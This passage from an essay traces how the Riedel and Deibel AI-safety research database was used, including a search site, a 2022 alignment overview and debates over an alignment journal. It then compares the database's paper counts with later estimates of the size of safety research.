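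A move to blog posts could account for the difference between technical and meta safety. Technical researchers had the Alignment Forum, which specialises in their subject, while many governance researchers worked at think tanks and university centres that publish reports. The count that includes web content did rise, from 125 to 161. Riedel and Deibel did not specify whether those totals cover all organisations or only the safety organisations. Web items on technical safety more than doubled in either case, from 33 to 79 if the totals cover all organisations, or from 52 to 111 if they cover only the safety organisations.

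That is a big increase, but it is weak evidence that researchers were writing posts instead of papers. A typical post contains less research than a typical paper, so one project could produce a single paper or a series of ten posts. The pair also picked posts haphazardly, so they may just have noticed more of the recent ones while building the database.

Researchers outside the safety organisations wrote 21% of the formal technical papers in the database for 2019 and 39% for 2020. The number of outside papers rose by 13, while the number from safety organisations fell by 23. The field may have been spreading beyond its original institutions, or the rise may reflect how the papers were found. Riedel and Deibel found outside papers mainly through other people's reviews and reading lists, several of which dated from 2020, so a thorough list of one year's papers could produce the same rise.

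The comparison with meta safety is less reliable than it looks, because CSET opened in 2019 and was still growing in 2020, so its new policy papers could have hidden a fall at older organisations. Counting each organisation's papers by year would show whether this happened, but Riedel and Deibel decided not to examine such trends until they understood the drop in technical papers. They told readers to trust the 2020 figures even less than those for earlier years.

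## How was the database used, and did it shape the debate about venues?

The gaps in the 2020 entries mattered to later users because they had no newer data. The main documented uses of the database are the RAFT benchmark, a search website and a 2022 overview of alignment research. In the same years, alignment researchers argued about whether their field needed a journal, but they do not seem to have used the database in that argument. Riedel later helped to start such a journal.

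### Reception and the search website

Rohin Shah recommended Riedel and Deibel's post in the Alignment Newsletter, especially to readers who wanted a sense of the people and organisations in technical AI safety. He liked that it showed the field from an angle he did not usually see. He did not discuss the analysis, because the newsletter focuses on the research itself. Shah had a connection to the database, since his newsletter's spreadsheet was one of its sources.

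In August 2021 Ozzie Gooen of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, which works on forecasting and evaluation, released AI Safety Papers, a website for searching the database. Gooen thought the spreadsheets were useful for analysis but hard to browse. The site worked like Google Scholar, with the newsletter's summaries shown beside the papers. Gooen wrote most of it in a few weeks, with feedback from Riedel, Deibel and Nuño Sempere.

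Gooen searched the site for the names of researchers and institutions and read the summaries to get a sense of how promising each one was. Riedel and Deibel had intended to help donors in a way much like this, though Gooen did not mention any grant that depended on the site.

One visitor reported searching for a surname and immediately finding their own manuscript. The visitor liked the summaries but could not find a list of tags, got nothing useful on a current research topic, and noticed that OpenAI's blog post *AI and Compute* was missing. Another user was glad to see Alignment Forum posts because they held so much of the community's knowledge. But the database's coverage of forums was patchy, so users could not tell from a failed search whether a relevant post existed.

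Gooen expected Riedel and Deibel to update the database every several months if people were interested. When the site opened, its newest data were from December 2020. A user later asked for papers from "the past couple of years" and offered to help find them. Riedel and Deibel do not appear to have released newer data, and a 2022 paper listed their database among the catalogues that nobody was updating. Without updates, it was a poor base for a living review, one of the projects they had hoped to support.

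### The 2022 overview of alignment research

That paper, *Researching Alignment Research* by Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), was also the most ambitious reuse of the database. Working through AI Safety Camp, one of the 17 safety organisations, they collected writing on alignment from many sources and released it as a dataset. They started from Riedel and Deibel's database and added articles that they found in other bibliographies or chose on their own judgment, as they explained in a companion post, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*.

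Kirchner and colleagues counted 2,138 articles on the Alignment Forum and 707 on arXiv, or about three forum posts for every preprint. This is not the ratio of forum posts to peer-reviewed papers, and many journal articles and policy reports are not on arXiv. The team also chose papers very conservatively to exclude irrelevant ones, which would have lowered the arXiv count.

Their first graph showed rapid growth on the Alignment Forum but a fall on arXiv after 2019. They suspected that they had missed recent papers, and tested this in three steps:

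1. They trained a simple statistical classifier to distinguish the alignment papers in their collection from other papers that those papers cited.
2. They ran it on papers from arXiv's artificial intelligence section, giving each a score between 0 and 1.
3. They added the papers that scored above 0.75, a cutoff they chose after skimming some of the papers and looking at how Alignment Forum posts scored.

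With these papers added, output on arXiv also rose rapidly. The fall had come from the way they collected papers.

This makes it more likely that missing papers also explain part of the fall that Riedel and Deibel found between 2019 and 2020. The evidence is not conclusive, because the classifier selects papers that resemble known alignment research, whatever motivated the work.

Kirchner and colleagues also used software to sort the articles into five groups by the similarity of their titles and abstracts. They skimmed each group and chose the labels agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment (for systems such as language models), AI governance and value alignment. Most of the work on foundations, meaning the basic concepts and mathematics of alignment, was on the Alignment Forum, so a count based on formal papers would miss more of it than of other kinds of work. The foundations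 group contained most of the field's seminal work, but a few people wrote much of it, and it had little connection to the more applied work on agents and tools.

The groups are only approximate. The team warned that formatting differences between forum posts and arXiv papers could affect the sorting, and that counting articles favours questions that are easier to write about.

A survey by Thibodeau and colleagues from the same year also suggests that the forum was important. *Unintentional AI safety research* reports that about half of the respondents called the Alignment Forum their primary platform for sharing research. That figure depends heavily on who answered, since regular forum users would be more likely to name it.

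### The 2021 proposal for a journal

The Alignment Forum's founders had chosen a forum over a journal or conference because they thought it could provide faster and more comprehensive peer review. In January 2021, a few weeks after the database came out, the researcher Adam Shimi argued on the forum that this review was not deep enough and proposed a Journal of AI Alignment.

Shimi's main concern was work that machine-learning conferences were unlikely to accept. Two examples were *Logical Induction*, on how to assign probabilities to unproven mathematical statements, and *Risks from Learned Optimization*, on how training could produce a model with goals of its own. Shimi thought comments on the forum were rarely as thorough as a good review. The best criticism was in private Google Docs, which most readers could not see, and newcomers had no way to get such feedback on their work.

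Several people doubted that peer review would help. A researcher who had published a few physics papers could remember only one useful comment from a reviewer, about a typo in an equation, and regarded the rest as gatekeeping. Another commenter saw peer review mainly as quality control, and thought people were more likely to get feedback that advances a field, such as a suggestion to combine two ideas, in a shared document or a comment thread.

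One commenter objected that a journal exists mainly to certify good work, which a new journal without a reputation cannot do. Conferences such as NeurIPS were already becoming friendlier to safety papers, and the researchers who wrote them would review later ones. This commenter suggested waiting another year and a half to three years, until conferences were rejecting many excellent papers and the field had enough professors at top universities to give a journal some standing. Another commenter feared that a separate journal would cut safety researchers off from the rest of AI.

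Shimi accepted some of this and suggested a smaller experiment, in which forum users would earn tokens by reviewing other people's posts and spend them to have their own posts reviewed.

Both sides argued from their own experience of publishing. The database could have shown them how many papers from the 17 organisations had got into journals and conferences, but not whether the reviews had been any good.

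### From the Proceedings of ILIAD to the Alignment Journal

Riedel later worked on the same problem with Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel. In August 2024 about 120 people attended ILIAD, a conference in Berkeley on alignment research, and the two tried publishing papers from it as a trial run for a journal. In *Proceedings of ILIAD*, Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025) argued that conceptual and mathematical work on alignment still lacked a good academic venue. They thought some academics saw alignment research as sloppy and ignorant of earlier work, while some alignment researchers saw academia as slow and unwilling to confront hard problems. They found a good deal of truth in both complaints.

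The first issue had nine papers and took more than eight months to produce. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel had asked everyone who submitted a paper to review two others, assigned at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. The two had worried most about getting too few submissions, but they received enough and were pleased with the quality. For the next issue, they offered about $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one.

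In 2026 Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, a former research scientist at Australia's national science agency, announced the Alignment Journal. They complained that journals were slow, that conferences were short-sighted and relied on rushed reviewers from a limited pool, and that attention on forums was uneven. They also thought workshops were expensive to attend, had poor quality control and did not give researchers the formal publications they need for their careers.

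One of their remedies is to pay reviewers. Their sample formula is

payment = ($100 + $20 × pages) × quality + $100 × weeks early + $300 for a reviewer abstract

where quality is 1 for a standard review and 2 for an excellent one, and the nominal deadline is four weeks. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. An excellent review of the same paper, delivered two weeks early and with a reviewer abstract, would earn $1,500. The founders thought an average of about $3,000 per paper would be reasonable.

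The reviewer abstract is a short public text in which a reviewer describes a paper's strengths, its weaknesses and who would benefit from reading it. Normally, readers see little of the reviewers' work beyond the fact that a journal accepted the paper. Authors who cannot agree with the reviewers on the wording can withdraw the paper. The founders worried that this would cause conflict, but saw very little when they tried it at the 2025 ILIAD conference. The abstracts partly answer the doubts from 2021, because they can help readers even when the review does little to improve the paper.

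The founders themselves listed several objections to paying reviewers. Reviewers might dispute an editor's view of their work, editors might favour their friends, and outsiders might see the scheme as a way for researchers to pocket charitable money. Some government employees could not accept payment, so the founders planned to let reviewers donate the money to a non-profit instead.

Readers raised other concerns. One asked whether the journal would take very speculative philosophy, and the reply was that even a slight impression of softness could hurt a new technical journal. Another worried about poor AI-written papers. Riedel replied that the editors expected to reject these by hand at first, and that he did not yet know how soon they would need automated tools.

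The Alignment Journal has a narrower scope than the database. It is currently unlikely to review work on AI governance, a large part of what the database calls meta safety. Its editors also reject most benchmark papers without review, along with papers on training techniques judged mainly by performance. These rules would probably exclude both Hendrycks papers that Steinhardt and Riedel argued about. The editors judge a paper by its correctness, insight and value to researchers, so they do not have to guess why somebody wrote it.

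The Alignment Journal also has some of the prestige that the critics in 2021 thought was missing. Its eight senior editors include professors at MIT and Stanford, and its advisers include Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026. By early September 2026 it was inviting selected authors to submit papers, and it planned to open submissions to everyone in October.

Riedel is the only clear link between the database and the journal. He may have learned something about the problem from cataloguing the field's papers, but he did not give the database as a reason for starting the journal. He and Gietelink Oldenziel said instead that fields such as game theory had benefited from an early conference followed by a journal. The journal's founders also described the ILIAD conferences as a precursor.

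### How later counts compare

More recent counts of safety research are much higher than the database's, partly because the field has grown and partly because the definitions differ.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2026, based on its title and abstract. The model classified 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as safety papers. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, not counting that year's NeurIPS. The critic who in 2021 expected these conferences to become more welcoming seems to have been right, although the figures do not show whether the conferences accept the conceptual work that Shimi was worried about.

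The largest category in that count is interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. *Thread: Circuits*, which Riedel and Deibel rejected, belongs to this field.

The same count includes nine safety papers from the three conferences in 2019 and 26 in 2020, while the database's total for formal technical papers fell in 2020. Both can be right, because the database also covers preprints, workshops and other venues. But the rise at the conferences makes a general slump in technical safety research less likely.

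The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of CSET, defines AI safety much more broadly. In *The state of global AI safety research*, ETO estimated that researchers released about 30,000 articles related to AI safety between 2017 and 2022. That is about 5,000 a year, compared with about 72 a year in the database's core set. ETO's count included work on algorithmic fairness, gender bias and explainable machine learning, most of which would fail the database's test of motivation.

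| Source | What it counts | Years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riedel and Deibel, core set | Formal research motivated by TAI safety and linked to 17 organisations | 2016–2020 | About 360 |
| Kirchner and colleagues, arXiv | Conservatively chosen alignment papers, before the correction | Up to 2022 | 707 |
| Kirchner and colleagues, forum | Alignment Forum posts | Up to 2022 | 2,138 |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Safety papers at three conferences, chosen by a language model | 2019–2026 | 2,328 |
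| ETO | Articles related to AI safety, including fairness and explainability | 2017–2022 | About 30,000 |

ETO's later figures are higher still. Its *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at an American organisation and gives their share as 21%, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. Even with this broad definition, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* described safety research as a tiny part of AI research.

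Counting people avoids the question of which papers to include, but it still requires deciding who works on safety. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the field has about 600 full-time technical workers and 500 non-technical ones. The post's author estimated each organisation's staff from its website, LinkedIn and publications, and counted 67 active technical organisations. Commenters questioned the low figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the author agreed that the count could be missing people who work on safety only some of the time.

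That analysis's estimate of 21% annual growth in technical staff is probably too low. The author assumed that every organisation had always been its present size, so the model has 30 safety researchers at DeepMind as far back as 2010. This makes the early field look too large and its later growth too slow. The model estimated about 50 people in the whole field in 2015, but a commenter who was around then remembered 30 at most, and the author accepted that 50 was too high.
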